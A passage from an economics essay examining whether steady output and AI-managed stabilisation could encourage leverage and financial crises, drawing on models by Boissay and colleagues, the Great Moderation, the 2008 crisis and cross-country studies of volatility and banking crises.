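Good evidence supports the rule as a description of real behaviour. In a summary for the New York Fed's blog, Adrian and Boyarchenko (2013) show that American securities dealers had high leverage when their value-at-risk was low, and vice versa. In 2004, the big investment banks adopted the Basel II international capital rules, which include value-at-risk limits.

Adrian and Boyarchenko also modeled a regulator that fixed leverage at one number regardless of volatility. Intermediaries never got into distress, and consumption was exactly as volatile as productivity. With the volatility-based rule, consumption grew faster and was steadier in normal times, but crises occurred. Households could still be better off under this rule despite the crises, even when the regulator had not chosen the best α. Tightening a loose rule made households better off by preventing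 crises. Past a certain point, further tightening made them worse off because intermediaries took on too little risk and financed too little investment. Adrian and Boyarchenko wrote in 2013 that economists did not understand well how large this trade-off is in practice, so the model can't show whether today's rules are too loose.

### Does steadier output mean fewer crises?

Neither model includes a central bank that smooths the economy, so neither can show how stabilisation policy itself affects crisis risk. *Monetary Policy and Endogenous Financial Crises* (Boissay, Collard and colleagues, 2025) does include one, and finds that steadying output makes crises rarer and milder.

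In this model, crises come from fear among lenders. Each quarter 5% of firms turn out to be unproductive. Ideally those firms would sell their machines and lend the money to productive firms, but lenders can't tell them apart. An unproductive firm could instead borrow, buy more machines and disappear with part of the loan. It prefers to sell its machines and lend as long as lending pays well, which depends on the return on capital. If that return drops below a threshold, lenders trust nobody and the credit market shuts, even though no borrower has defaulted. The machines of unproductive firms then stand idle, which cuts the economy's productivity by 1 − 0.95^0.36, or 1.8%.

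The return on capital tends to fall during a long boom, since each additional machine adds less than the one before. Toward the end, a modest setback is enough to close the market. People see the crisis coming, and in up to a third of crises its probability one quarter ahead is above 95%. Their expectations make things worse, because households that expect a recession save more, their savings finance more machines, and the return falls further. No single household could prevent the crisis by saving less.

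Boissay and colleagues compared several policies in long simulations. Most of the policies were Taylor rules, which set the interest rate from inflation and from how far output is from its normal level. They chose the model's settings so that, under John Taylor's original rule, the economy spends 10% of its time in crisis, about as much as rich countries have since 1980. They measured each policy's welfare loss as the permanent cut in consumption that would hurt people as much as living under that policy instead of in an ideal economy.

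| Policy | Time in crisis | Fall in output in a crisis | Standard deviation of inflation | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's original rule | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 points | 0.58% |
| Same rule, three times the response to output | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2.0 points | 1.87% |
| Inflation always exactly on target | 9.6% | 7.5% | 0 | 0.23% |
| Inflation on target, except to head off a crisis | None, but 18.8% in stress | None | 0.5 points | 0.10% |

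In Boissay and colleagues' model, a central bank that responds more strongly to output cuts the time spent in crisis by almost two thirds. Households save less for bad times when output is steadier, and higher interest rates in booms slow the accumulation of machines. This is the reverse of the volatility paradox. People save less in calmer times in both models, but the savings serve different purposes. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, experts run down the cushion that absorbs losses, so the economy stays fragile. In Boissay and colleagues' model, households finance fewer surplus machines, so the economy becomes safer. The effect of AI-managed stability would therefore depend on which kind of saving shrank. For banks, whose equity is a cushion, Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model seems the better guide.

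Steadying inflation does much less for financial stability. With inflation perfectly on target, the economy is in crisis almost as often as under Taylor's rule, and the crises are deeper. This is partly because booms in the model usually come from rising productivity, which pushes inflation down. A central bank trying to steady inflation then cuts interest rates, which adds to the investment boom. If strong demand caused the boom, inflation would rise, and the higher rates used to bring it down would also slow the build-up. An AI system told to stabilise only inflation could therefore meet its target perfectly while crises became deeper. This is an inference from the model, which represents the policymaker as a fixed formula.

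People in the model still prefer stable inflation. Of the three policies without a backstop, the one that triples the response to output has by far the fewest crises but the largest welfare loss, because its swings in inflation reduce welfare more than preventing crises raises it. This result is fragile. An earlier version, by Boissay, Collard and colleagues (2021), reported that departing from strict inflation targeting and responding to output both reduced crises and raised welfare. The 2025 version also reports fewer crises, but it reports lower welfare for standard Taylor rules.

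A surprise cut in interest rates lowers the chance of a crisis now, because it raises spending and the return on capital. But rates that stay low for years raise the chance later, because they encourage investment until the return is poor. When Boissay and colleagues removed every shock except policy surprises, the typical crisis came after a long period of unexpectedly low rates, when the central bank tightened abruptly three quarters in a row. *The Financial (In)Stability Real Interest Rate, r* has the same conflict between present and future stability in a model with banks, where the later danger comes from banks seeking higher yields. A policymaker that never surprised anyone would avoid the crises that policy surprises cause, and a well-understood AI system might come closer to that than a committee does.

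### What if the policymaker always steps in?

The model in the last row of the table comes closest to what people hope for from AI. The central bank keeps inflation on target until a crisis is about to break out, then loosens policy just enough to stop it. On average, this means accepting about 3 percentage points more inflation for a while. There are no crises, and the welfare loss is the smallest of any policy Boissay and colleagues tried.

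But the economy now spends 18.8% of its time in "stress", meaning that a crisis would happen if the central bank did nothing. With no such backstop, it would spend about half as much time, 9.6%, in crisis. A crisis gets rid of surplus capital, so a policy that prevents the crisis leaves the surplus in place, even if people don't become careless. After a long investment boom, policy is still far from normal six years later, and if the central bank tightens too quickly, the crisis happens after all. The statistics would show low inflation and no crises, but in almost one year in five, avoiding a crisis would depend on the policymaker getting it right.

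Boissay and colleagues assume that the backstop never fails. As a rough estimate, it would have to fail in about half of the stressed periods (9.6/18.8) before the economy spent more time in crisis than it does without a backstop. Even a fairly unreliable backstop would therefore reduce the time spent in crisis, although the crises it failed to prevent would start from a larger surplus and might be deeper. The central bank also needs to be free to set interest rates below zero, which it does in 6.8% of the stressed periods under the version built on Taylor's rule.

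Brunnermeier and Sannikov's results leave less room for mistakes. They considered a government that gives experts money only when their net worth is almost gone. When outside risk is 0.1%, this removes much of the extra volatility and costs households little, but at 1% it achieves far less, raising welfare per unit of capital only from 1.111 to 1.117. If the government restores only part of the experts' net worth, the rescue has about the same effect as cutting outside risk, which leaves the forced sales as severe as before.

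## Did the Great Moderation cause the 2008 crisis?

The Great Moderation is the period from the mid-1980s to 2007 when output and inflation in rich countries were unusually steady. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed, so the period is economists' closest thing to a trial run of a very well-managed economy. The calm probably helped cause the crisis by making heavy borrowing look safe. But bankers, regulators and foreign savers also changed their behaviour in those years, and their effects are hard to separate from that of the calm.

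### How calm was it?

*Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?* (Kim and Nelson, 1999) and *Output Fluctuations in the United States* (McConnell and Perez Quiros, 1998) both date the start of the Great Moderation to the first quarter of 1984. McConnell and Perez Quiros tested each quarter in the middle 70% of their sample as a possible break and found the strongest evidence for that one. The variance of output growth was more than four times as large before 1984 as afterwards. Kim and Nelson also found that the gap between growth rates in booms and recessions had narrowed.

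Stock and Watson (2003) found in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* that 78% of 168 American data series were at least 15% less volatile in the 1990s than over the whole period since about 1960.

| United States | Average yearly growth | Standard deviation of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 4.3% | 2.0 points |
| 1970s | 3.2% | 2.7 points |
| 1980s | 2.9% | 2.6 points |
| 1990–2001 | 3.0% | 1.5 points |

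After 1984, the volatility of house-building and of changes in inflation each fell by almost half. But the yield on ten-year government bonds moved about 13% more from year to year than before. The calm in output and prices did not automatically extend to the financial markets where banks make and lose money.

### Was it policy, structural change or luck?

Some economists credit central banks for the calm. Others credit changes in the economy's structure, such as computers that help firms keep the right amount of stock, or the shift from manufacturing to services. A third group thinks the shocks got smaller.

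While he was a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Bernanke made the best-known case that better monetary policy helped steady the economy, in *The Great Moderation* (2004). An oil shock raises prices and lowers output, so a central bank that fights the inflation deepens the slump. If policymakers had already been doing as well as they could, steadier inflation should have come with less steady output. But both became steadier after 1984. Bernanke's explanation is that policy in the late 1960s and 1970s had been far from its best. Policymakers thought they could hold unemployment lower than the economy could sustain, and they blamed the resulting inflation on forces outside their control, such as unions and oil producers. They swung between loose and tight money, which unsettled output as well as prices.

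Stock and Watson estimate that between 1960 and 1978, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only about 0.75 percentage points for each 1-point rise in inflation, so borrowing became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Between 1984 and 2001, it raised them by about 1.75 points for the same rise.

To find out how much this mattered, Stock and Watson built a model in which they could swap the old and new policy rules and the old and new shocks. With the old rule and the old shocks, the standard deviation of growth was 2.54 points. Changing only the rule lowered it to 2.41, changing only the shocks lowered it to 1.59, and using the later values of everything lowered it to 1.41. Policy's share of the fall in variance is therefore (2.54² − 2.41²)/(2.54² − 1.41²), or 14%.

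Other plausible settings put policy's share mostly between 10% and 25%. Stock and Watson attributed another 20–30% to identifiable luck, namely smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices. They called the remaining 40–60% unknown luck, meaning that forecasting errors shrank for reasons they couldn't find. They rejected structural change as a main cause because neither better inventory management nor the shift to services fitted the size and timing of the fall in volatility.

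Bernanke objects that good policy can look like luck. Economists infer shocks from movements that their models fail to explain. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* quotes Charles Bean of the Bank of England on this point: "shocks are not measured directly, only their consequences". If firms trust the central bank to keep inflation low, they pass on less of a rise in oil prices, and economists measure the same rise as a smaller shock. This is a case of the Lucas critique, the warning that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Stock and Watson held the shocks fixed when they swapped the rules, so their method would count any such effect as luck.

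But the policy explanation is incomplete too. The Congressional Research Service's *Why Has the Economy Become Less Volatile?* notes that economists usually credit good policy with longer expansions and shallower recessions, but growth also became smoother from one quarter to the next. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so they don't explain this smoothing well. Bernanke himself conceded that inflation was already stable in the 1950s, when output was still volatile.

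If luck caused most of the Great Moderation, the period is weaker evidence of how successful policy affects risk-taking. It could still show how people respond to calm, since borrowers couldn't tell whether the calm came from luck or policy. But the crisis may then have come when luck ran out and shocks of the old size hit people who had borrowed as if such shocks were gone. Stock and Watson warned four years before the crisis that the quiet "could well be a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times". An AI system that really reduced volatility would not fail in that particular way.

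Stock and Watson had 168 data series and nearly two decades of calm to study, but they couldn't explain about half of it. A country with an AI policymaker would have just as much trouble working out what had caused its own calm, and its government would be tempted to credit the AI.

### What happened to borrowing

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector's debt grew from $3 trillion in 1978 to $36 trillion in 2007, more than doubling relative to the economy. Household debt rose from 80% of annual disposable income in 1993 to almost 130% by mid-2006, and mortgages made up more than three quarters of the increase, according to the commission's figures in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*.

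Worth's *Lessons from the Fall* reports the commission's finding that some firms had $40 of debt for every $1 of capital, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of their assets could ruin them. The commission found a ratio of 75 to 1 at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies, counting the loans they guaranteed. At that ratio, a fall of about 1.3% is enough.

Regulators had trouble noticing this because their main measure suggested the opposite. Bank capital rules weight each asset by its supposed risk. If a bank must hold capital of 8% of its weighted assets, $100 of loans with a weight of 50% require $4 of capital, and $100 of securities with a weight of 20% require $1.60. A bank that replaces the loans with the securities and reduces its capital to match looks no weaker under the rule, though it can now absorb a much smaller loss. *Central Bank Stress Tests*,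 an article from the Cato Institute, plots average risk weight and leverage for 16 large banks from 1993 to 2011. The average risk weight kept falling, which suggested that the banks were getting safer, while leverage, which ignores risk weights, rose until 2008.

Investors also charged less for risk. In mid-2007, American high-yield bonds, issued by companies with weak credit ratings, yielded about 2.4 percentage points more than government bonds. In December 2008, the gap was more than 20 points.

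The timing fits the volatility paradox only partly. Under the 2.5-standard-deviation rule, a bank whose assets calmed as much as American output did would have increased its leverage about 1.7 times. But share prices were turbulent around the turn of the century. The VIX, which measures expected swings in share prices, averaged about 25 between 1998 and 2002 and fell to about 13 only in 2005 and 2006. Banks that set their leverage by market volatility therefore had the strongest incentive to borrow in the last few years before the crisis. Households, whose main worry is losing a job, had experienced a steadier economy for much longer.

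The calm years were a poor guide to what came next. American output fell by about 4% in the year to mid-2009. The chance of such a year was below 1 in 500,000 under a bell curve with the average and standard deviation of the 1990s. With the standard deviation of the 1970s instead, it was about 1 in 200. In a 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, the Bank of England's Andrew Haldane concluded that banks' risk models had contributed to a decade of credit boom and then to the bust.

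### Rajan's warning

Some people saw the danger in time. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told central bankers that finance had probably become riskier. He was speaking at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, at a conference that celebrated Alan Greenspan's years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. The written version, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), describes a mechanism very close to hidden tail risk.

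Fund managers earn more when they beat their rivals, and lose relatively little when they do badly. This gives them a reason to take risks that investors can't see. The easiest to hide are those that earn a little extra in most years and lose a lot in rare ones. Suppose a manager sells insurance against a mortgage collapse, which earns the fund an extra 1% in most years but loses it 60% in the one year in fifty when the collapse comes. On average the strategy loses about 0.2% a year (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60 ≈ −0.2), but the manager has an 82% chance of ten good years in a row, and will look skilled throughout. Managers also copy each other, because they are less likely to be fired for losing money when everyone else does too.

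Rajan thought banks were adding to the danger. They could now sell ordinary loans to investors, but they often kept the riskiest slice of what they sold and went looking for more complicated business. His evidence was that American banks' earnings had not become steadier and that banks in several countries had not moved further from default, measured by how many standard deviations their assets would have to fall before they couldn't pay their debts. In a calmer economy that distance should have grown unless banks were taking on more risk, though this can't show that calm was the reason they did so.

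His paper also argues that when company accounts are suspect, banks employ forensic accountants who can tell good firms from bad. As accounts become trustworthy, banks let these specialists go, and then have nobody to turn to when a scandal breaks. Something similar could happen if an AI system's forecasts were right for fifteen years, since banks and ministries would have less and less reason to pay for their own forecasters.

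Rajan's audience was not persuaded. Kohn (2005), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the formal reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He used the Great Moderation as evidence against Rajan. Output and inflation had varied much less for twenty years, which he thought was probably in part because modern finance spread risk more widely. He also pointed out that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003, even though share prices had collapsed and companies had defaulted. Finally, he doubted that managers would risk their reputations, since most worked for institutions that meant to stay in business.

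Kohn's twenty good years were real, but they could not show that a crisis had become unlikely, any more than twenty quiet years could in Economy B. He acknowledged that people might well "perceive the economy as more stable than it is" or think central banks had more power than they did. But he thought investors had learned otherwise from the market falls of 1987, 1998 and 2001, which policy had cushioned but not prevented.

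Rajan drew the opposite lesson from the same episodes, saying in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009) that the successes of 1998 and 2001 had led to a feeling that "the Fed can take care of it". Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate, showed similar faith in economic management when he told the American Economic Association in 2003 that the problem of preventing depressions had "been solved, for all practical purposes", according to MR Online's *Bernanke and “The Great Moderation” Four Years Later*. Rajan also admitted that he had not expected a crisis that severe.

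He was right, but that doesn't settle whether calm caused the crisis, because the main causes he identified were pay, competition and deregulation, which would distort incentives in a less stable economy too. Calm makes the problem worse because investors can mistake the returns from hidden risks for skill for longer. If the mortgage collapse in the example had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, the manager's chance of ten good years in a row would drop from 82% to 35%, and investors would usually discover the risk sooner.

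### What else could explain the borrowing?

Many things changed between 1984 and 2007, and any of them could have encouraged debt.

Deregulation let banks compete harder and grow larger. It also started before the Great Moderation, and the long rise in financial debt that the commission measured begins in 1978.

**Securitisation** is the bundling of loans into securities that investors can buy. It let lenders pass on much of the risk of a mortgage, which gave them less reason to care whether the borrower could repay.

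Large inflows of foreign savings helped keep long-term interest rates low in the United States. The country's current-account deficit, roughly what it had to borrow from abroad each year, reached about 6% of output in 2006.

The Federal Reserve held its main interest rate at 1% from mid-2003 to mid-2004, which made borrowing cheap. Kohn said those low rates "were, in fact, intended to stimulate risk-taking". But household debt was already climbing fast in the late 1990s, when the rate was mostly above 5%.

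**Housing policy** in the United States promoted home ownership, partly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, proposed a sensible test for these causes. Europe had a credit bubble too, so a good explanation should apply there as well as in the United States. By that standard, neither American housing policy nor anything unique to American regulation is sufficient by itself. Weak international rules on bank capital pass the test. So does the Great Moderation, because output and inflation became steadier in most large industrial countries at about the same time.

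But steady growth evidently doesn't lead to reckless borrowing or financial disaster everywhere. Canada and Australia had the same stability, yet no large bank collapsed in either country in 2008. German households reduced their debts relative to income in the years before the crisis, although some German banks lost heavily on American mortgage securities.

Calm may also have contributed to the rival causes, low interest rates and light regulation, which makes their effects even harder to separate. The Federal Reserve could hold its rate at 1% because inflation was low and stable. Kohn described Greenspan's doctrine as a belief that private interest and new technology would advance welfare in "a stable macroeconomic environment", so the case for light regulation also assumed stability. If so, an analysis that held interest rates and regulation fixed would underestimate the effect of calm,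 because it would leave out the part that came through them.

Evidence from outside this episode supports the general mechanism. Using data for up to 60 countries, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) found in *Learning from History* that long spells of low stock-market volatility lead to a build-up of credit and leverage. But US stock-market volatility was not low for most of the Great Moderation, so the result applies best to its last few years.

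The calm of the Great Moderation seems most likely to have determined how long the boom could last. A deep recession in the 1990s, with millions of people missing mortgage payments, would have frightened lenders well before household debt reached 130% of income. Loose rules and low interest rates determined how much debt people could take on in the meantime.

### Steady growth under tight rules, 1945 to 1971

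Between 1945 and about 1971, rich countries grew quickly and had almost no banking crises, which is the best evidence that prosperity need not end in one. During those years, governments capped the interest banks could pay, limited competition between them, and restricted the movement of money across borders.

Rajan describes how this made American bankers extremely conservative. Their salaries were largely fixed, so they gained little from a successful gamble, and a bad one could set off a run by depositors. Depositors' money was safe, shareholders earned a steady profit, and borrowers had little choice of lender. He concludes that "the whole system was very inefficient", and some of the people who got mortgages in the 1990s would probably not have got one in the 1950s.

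This period was less calm than the Great Moderation. The American economy grew faster in the 1960s than in the 1990s but less steadily, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points against 1.5, and output was more volatile still just after the war. The crash therefore came in the smoother economy, even though banks had stayed sound in the more volatile one. On this evidence, banks' freedom to respond to good times matters more than how smooth those times are.

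The rules were only part of the explanation. People still remembered the Depression, and fast growth made old debts easier to carry. The rules also didn't stop the post-war rise in debt that Minsky described, though they may have slowed it.

### What has happened since 2008

The calm came back, at least in the United States. Yearly growth stayed between about 1.5% and 3% from 2010 to 2019, a narrower range than in the 1990s, and the expansion became the longest on record. The VIX averaged about 11 in 2017, its lowest yearly average. The euro area, however, had a second recession between 2011 and 2013.

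This time American household debt fell, from about 130% of disposable income before the crisis to about 100% in 2019. Stricter lending rules and recent memories of foreclosure are both likely reasons. But corporate debt rose to a record share of the economy.

After the crisis, banks had to hold more capital, but investors didn't seem to think this had made them much safer. Sarin and Summers (2016) expected market data to show a large fall in bank risk. Instead, measures of volatility were, if anything, higher than before the crisis, particularly outside the United States. The new rules may have achieved little. Alternatively, the pre-crisis figures may have been much too low because investors then saw no danger, in which case the comparison reflects investors' perceptions more than the banks' actual risk. The data fit either explanation.

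The next shock was the pandemic. American share prices fell by 34% in less than five weeks in February and March 2020, and even the market for US government bonds, normally the safest investment, nearly stopped functioning as investors rushed to get cash. The sellers included hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to profit from tiny price differences between government bonds and contracts to buy them later. Lenders financed so many of these trades because they look almost riskless in a quiet market. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about six weeks, and the panic stopped.

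During the decade of calm before 2020, leverage built up outside the banks while the usual measures looked excellent. A virus set off the 2020 crisis, though, so it is not an example of prosperity bringing about its own end. The banks kept lending, which suggests that their extra capital helped. But the central bank also intervened, so nobody can say how they would have fared without its support.

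The bank failures of 2023 are more closely connected to economic policy. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender with about $209 billion of assets, had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were near zero. The bonds carried almost no risk of default, and their prices had been steady. When inflation surged, the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to at least 4.5% eleven months later, and the prices of old bonds fell. By the end of 2022 the bank had losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its reported profits and equity. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Signature Bank failed within days, and First Republic failed in May.

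In this case the stabiliser caused the shock. Low and steady rates had encouraged the bank to buy long-term bonds, which lost value when officials raised rates to bring inflation down. An AI system that kept rates steady for years could create the same exposure. If inflation then rose, it would have to choose between imposing the losses and letting inflation continue. This parallel is an inference, since human officials set the rates in 2022, and most banks with similar bonds survived.

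The US authorities guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including the large majority above the insurance limit. No recession followed, and American output grew by more than 2% that year.

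## Does calm come before crises in the longer record?

The Great Moderation is a single episode, and calm is only one of several possible explanations for the borrowing that went with it. Economists have therefore used records from many countries, some going back to the nineteenth century, to test whether crises tend to follow calm. They find that banking crises are more common after several unusually quiet years in the stock market, and that growth in heavily indebted economies is a little steadier but more lopsided, with large falls and few large rises. Both findings rest on fewer crises than the size of the datasets suggests.

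### Quiet share markets and banking crises

The broadest evidence comes from Danielsson and colleagues, who collected share prices for 60 countries up to 2010. Only the American and British records start in 1800, and the average record covers 62 years. Together they cover about 3,700 country-years, in which 259 banking crises began.

For each country and year, they calculated the standard deviation of twelve monthly inflation-adjusted share returns. Each twelve-month period ended in June, and they used only the years before a crisis, which left a gap of at least six months. Without the gap, price swings from the start of a crisis would have counted as volatility that came before it.

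They measured calm against each country's own trend, because volatility averages 16% a year in developed countries and more than 50% in Turkey, and it drifts over the decades within each country. They estimated this slowly moving trend with a filter that fits a smooth line to the data. The trend for any year uses only data up to that year. If the trend is 18% and volatility is 14% this year, "low volatility" is −4 and "high volatility" is 0. If volatility is 23% instead, "high volatility" is 5 and "low volatility" is 0.

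Finally, they estimated how the chance of a crisis starting in a given year depends on these two variables' averages over the previous five years, controlling for income, inflation, government debt, political institutions, region and decade.

After those allowances, the level of volatility did not predict crises. This is partly because both unusually low and unusually high volatility seem to raise the risk, and a straight line fitted to a U-shaped relation comes out flat. Low volatility clearly raised the chance of a crisis. High volatility may have raised it too, but the estimate was smaller and too imprecise to be sure.

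For each percentage point that volatility stayed below its trend over five years, the yearly chance of a crisis rose by about 1 percentage point. The average country's yearly chance is 2.9%, so this is an increase of about a third. If the extra point lasted for twenty years, the chance of at least one crisis would rise from about 45% to 55%. That increase matters, but nobody could detect it from one country's experience. The effect was larger in developed countries (1.4 points) than in emerging ones (0.6 points).

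The effect also depends on how many previous years are counted. It was 0.6 points with one year, peaked at 1.0 with five, and fell to 0.8 with ten. With eleven it was no longer statistically significant. Danielsson and colleagues think people need a few years to change their expectations and build up debts, and that after a long time the calm stops seeming unusual, so it no longer leads them to take excessive risks. A country that had a crisis in the previous five years was less likely to have another, which fits Minsky's view that people who remember a crisis are careful.

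The fading may also come from the method. When calm lasts for decades, the trend falls to match it. If an AI system kept markets quiet for thirty years, this measure would eventually show no unusual calm, however much people had borrowed. The result is therefore a better guide to the first decade of AI-managed stability than to the third.

### How much depends on a few crises?

Crises come in clusters, so the 259 crises provide far fewer than 259 independent pieces of evidence. The 2007–09 crisis alone is listed for 15 countries. Danielsson and colleagues therefore grouped the crises into 48 episodes and averaged volatility over the five years before each. On average, volatility was 0.53 points below trend, which is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048).

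The result looks weaker in their list of episodes than in the average. Volatility was below trend before 27 of the 48 episodes and above it before 21. The average also depends heavily on Argentina's crises of 1989, 1995 and 2001 and Peru's of 1999, when volatility had been 5 to 8 points below trend. Without those four, the average is −0.01. Both countries had hyperinflation around 1990, so the late 1990s there probably count as calm mainly by comparison with that period. The Scandinavian crises around 1990 and Japan's in 1992 followed some of the best-known credit booms, but volatility before them was above trend.

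This is a cruder test than the main one because it doesn't compare the years before crises with quiet years that weren't followed by a crisis. The main result is more robust. It held when Danielsson and colleagues left out the Great Depression, the world wars and all the big international crises since 1978, and when they measured volatility and the trend in several other ways.

The link between calm and later crises did not hold in every sample, though. Before 1914, the estimate had the opposite sign and was very imprecise. The paper attributes this to the small role of share markets at the time, when most banks were partnerships whose owners had different reasons to take risks. The link was also not significant in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises. The paper attributes this to the small number of crises in that sample, and the link reappeared in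 the same countries' full history. But rich countries in recent decades are the closest match to the economies most likely to hand policy to AI, and the evidence from them depends heavily on 2008.

### From calm to debt

The argument about AI-managed stability also depends on calm raising leverage. Danielsson and colleagues tested this using data on private credit in 37 countries since the 1960s and on the leverage of banks and other financial firms in 31 countries since the 1980s. Both tended to be further above trend after five years of low volatility. A 1% fall in volatility below trend went with about 0.7% more excess credit and 0.6% more excess leverage.

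Leverage rose even after controlling for the amount of credit in the economy. This suggests that financial firms not only lent more but also funded a larger share of their assets with borrowed money. The volatility paradox requires this behaviour, but the leverage estimate comes from only 118 observations, compared with 875 for credit.

The estimated effect of low volatility on crises did not shrink after allowing for unusually high credit. Its coefficient went from −0.31 to −0.51, although the two figures come from different samples and aren't strictly comparable. If calm caused crises only by increasing total credit, the effect should have shrunk. Calm may therefore also contribute to crises in ways that credit totals don't capture, such as the shorter loans and thinner safety margins that Minsky described.

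### Steadier growth, harder falls

The economy can become steadier while share prices become more volatile. *Macrofinancial History and the New Business Cycle Facts* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016) uses yearly data on 17 rich countries since 1870. The typical swing of output around its trend fell from about 3% before the First World War to 2% after 1972, while the typical swing of share prices rose from 13% to 25%. Danielsson and colleagues likewise found that average share volatility was highest during the Great Moderation. An AI system that steadied output and inflation might therefore leave share prices as volatile as before, in which case their result on quiet share markets would not apply.

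Jordà and colleagues examined how output growth differs when an economy has a lot of debt. Bank lending to households and firms was stable at about 50–60% of output for most of the period from 1900 to the 1970s, then rose from 62% in 1980 to 118% in 2010, mostly through mortgages. The table compares years when a country's credit was above its own average with years when it was below. The adjusted figures account for differences between countries and for the world's growth rate.

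| Growth of output per person, 1950–2013 | High credit | Low credit | High credit, adjusted | Low credit, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 points | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Skewness | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10th percentile | −1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a bell curve, and negative when the extreme outcomes are mostly falls. Over many centuries, Economy A would have a skewness of zero and Economy B about −4.4. Over twenty years without a crisis, B's skewness would also be about zero, so this statistic also fails to detect the risk of a crisis before one happens.

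Volatility is lower with high credit in both pairs of columns, and growth is clearly more lopsided. Jordà and colleagues conclude that high credit goes with "more spectacular crashes, and worse tail events". The bottom row only partly supports this. In the raw figures, the worst year in ten is much worse with high credit, but many of the low-credit years fall in the fast-growing 1950s and 1960s. After the adjustment, the difference disappears. In the full record since 1870, the worst year in ten is slightly better with high credit (−1.8% against −2.0%).

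This objection isn't decisive, because the 10th percentile is not far into the tail. In Economy B it would miss all the crises, as even the 5th percentile did. But the evidence for worse disasters in indebted economies then comes mainly from skewness, which a few events such as 2008 can change greatly.

Credit booms also brought benefits. After the Second World War, expansions lasted 10.2 years on average when credit grew fast and 7.0 when it grew slowly. Output fell about 3% in the recessions that followed fast credit growth and 2% in those that followed slow growth. Jordà and colleagues count this as a net gain of almost 11% of output over the cycle, but most of that gain comes from comparing a cycle of twelve years with one of about eight. Growth over the whole cycle averages roughly 2.3% a year with fast credit growth and 2.0% with slow, a much smaller advantage. These averages don't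 measure the harm to people who lose a job or a house in the recession.

### Are recessions worse relative to what people expect?

Jensen, Petrella and colleagues (2017), in *Leverage and Deepening Business Cycle Skewness*, found the same lopsidedness developing over time in the United States.

| United States | 1947–1984 | 1984–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of yearly growth | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
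| Skewness of yearly growth | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Average length of an expansion | 3.8 years | 7.9 years |
| Average speed of the fall in output in recessions, per year | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| The same speed divided by the earlier volatility of growth | 1.2 | 2.9 |

After 1984, recessions became milder in percentage terms but more than twice as severe relative to the economy's usual swings. Jensen and colleagues measured those swings over a five-year window ending a year before each recession.

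The last row is meaningful for a lender that sets its leverage by recent volatility, even though dividing by a smaller standard deviation automatically gives a larger number. If such a lender holds equity of 2.5 standard deviations and its assets move in step with output, it would lose about half its equity in an average year of recession before 1984 (1.2/2.5) and 116% of it after 1984. For a household with a fixed mortgage and a secure job, the row above is the better guide.

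The last row is also a poor guide to which recessions were disasters. The short recession of 1990–91 scores higher (3.6) than the one of 2007–09 (3.3) because growth had been especially smooth in the late 1980s. The United States had only three recessions between 1984 and 2016. Jensen and colleagues' confidence intervals for skewness overlap slightly between the two periods, even though they are 68% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. They found a similar change in the other G7 countries, but most of those countries also went through the 2008 crisis.

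Their explanation is the limit that lenders put on borrowing against assets. When the income of a household that has borrowed all it can changes, its spending changes by the full amount. A household below its limit can spread the change over time, and in the simplest version of their model it adjusts its current spending by only about half the change. A household just at its limit therefore spends about 5 more if its income rises by 10, because it no longer needs to borrow the maximum, but 10 less if its income falls by 10.

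When lenders let people borrow a larger share of an asset's value, fewer borrowers are at their limit in good times, which smooths the boom. In bad times, asset values fall, borrowers hit their limits again, and they have more debt to cut. In a full model of the economy, raising that share makes growth more skewed and accounts for about half of the change in skewness in the United States.

Jensen and colleagues also ranked American states by household debt relative to income before 2008. The ten most indebted and the ten least indebted states grew at about the same pace before and after the recession, but output fell much further in the most indebted states. Before 2008, the two groups differed clearly in their debt but not in their growth.

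### Safer next year, riskier the year after

Growth-at-risk research estimates how bad economic growth could be over the next few years, given conditions today. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) showed that US financial conditions help forecast how badly growth might turn out. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) extended this to 11 rich countries, mostly with data from 1973 to 2017, and to forecasts up to three years ahead. The "term structure" is how the risk changes with the length of the forecast.

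They use quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits the line closest to the data, counting misses above and below it equally. To estimate the 5th percentile, quantile regression counts each percentage point by which growth falls below the line 19 times as heavily as each percentage point by which it exceeds the line. This pushes the line down until only about 5% of outcomes lie beneath it.

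The index of financial conditions combines up to 17 series, mostly market prices, including share prices, how much they swing, and the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. Conditions are "easy" when borrowing is cheap and markets are quiet. The table shows the estimated effect of easing conditions by one unit, about one standard deviation.

| Growth averaged over the next | Change in the 5th percentile of growth |
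|---|---|
| 2 quarters | +0.9 points |
| 4 quarters | +0.8 points |
| 6 quarters | +0.3 points |
| 8 quarters | −0.2 points (not significant) |
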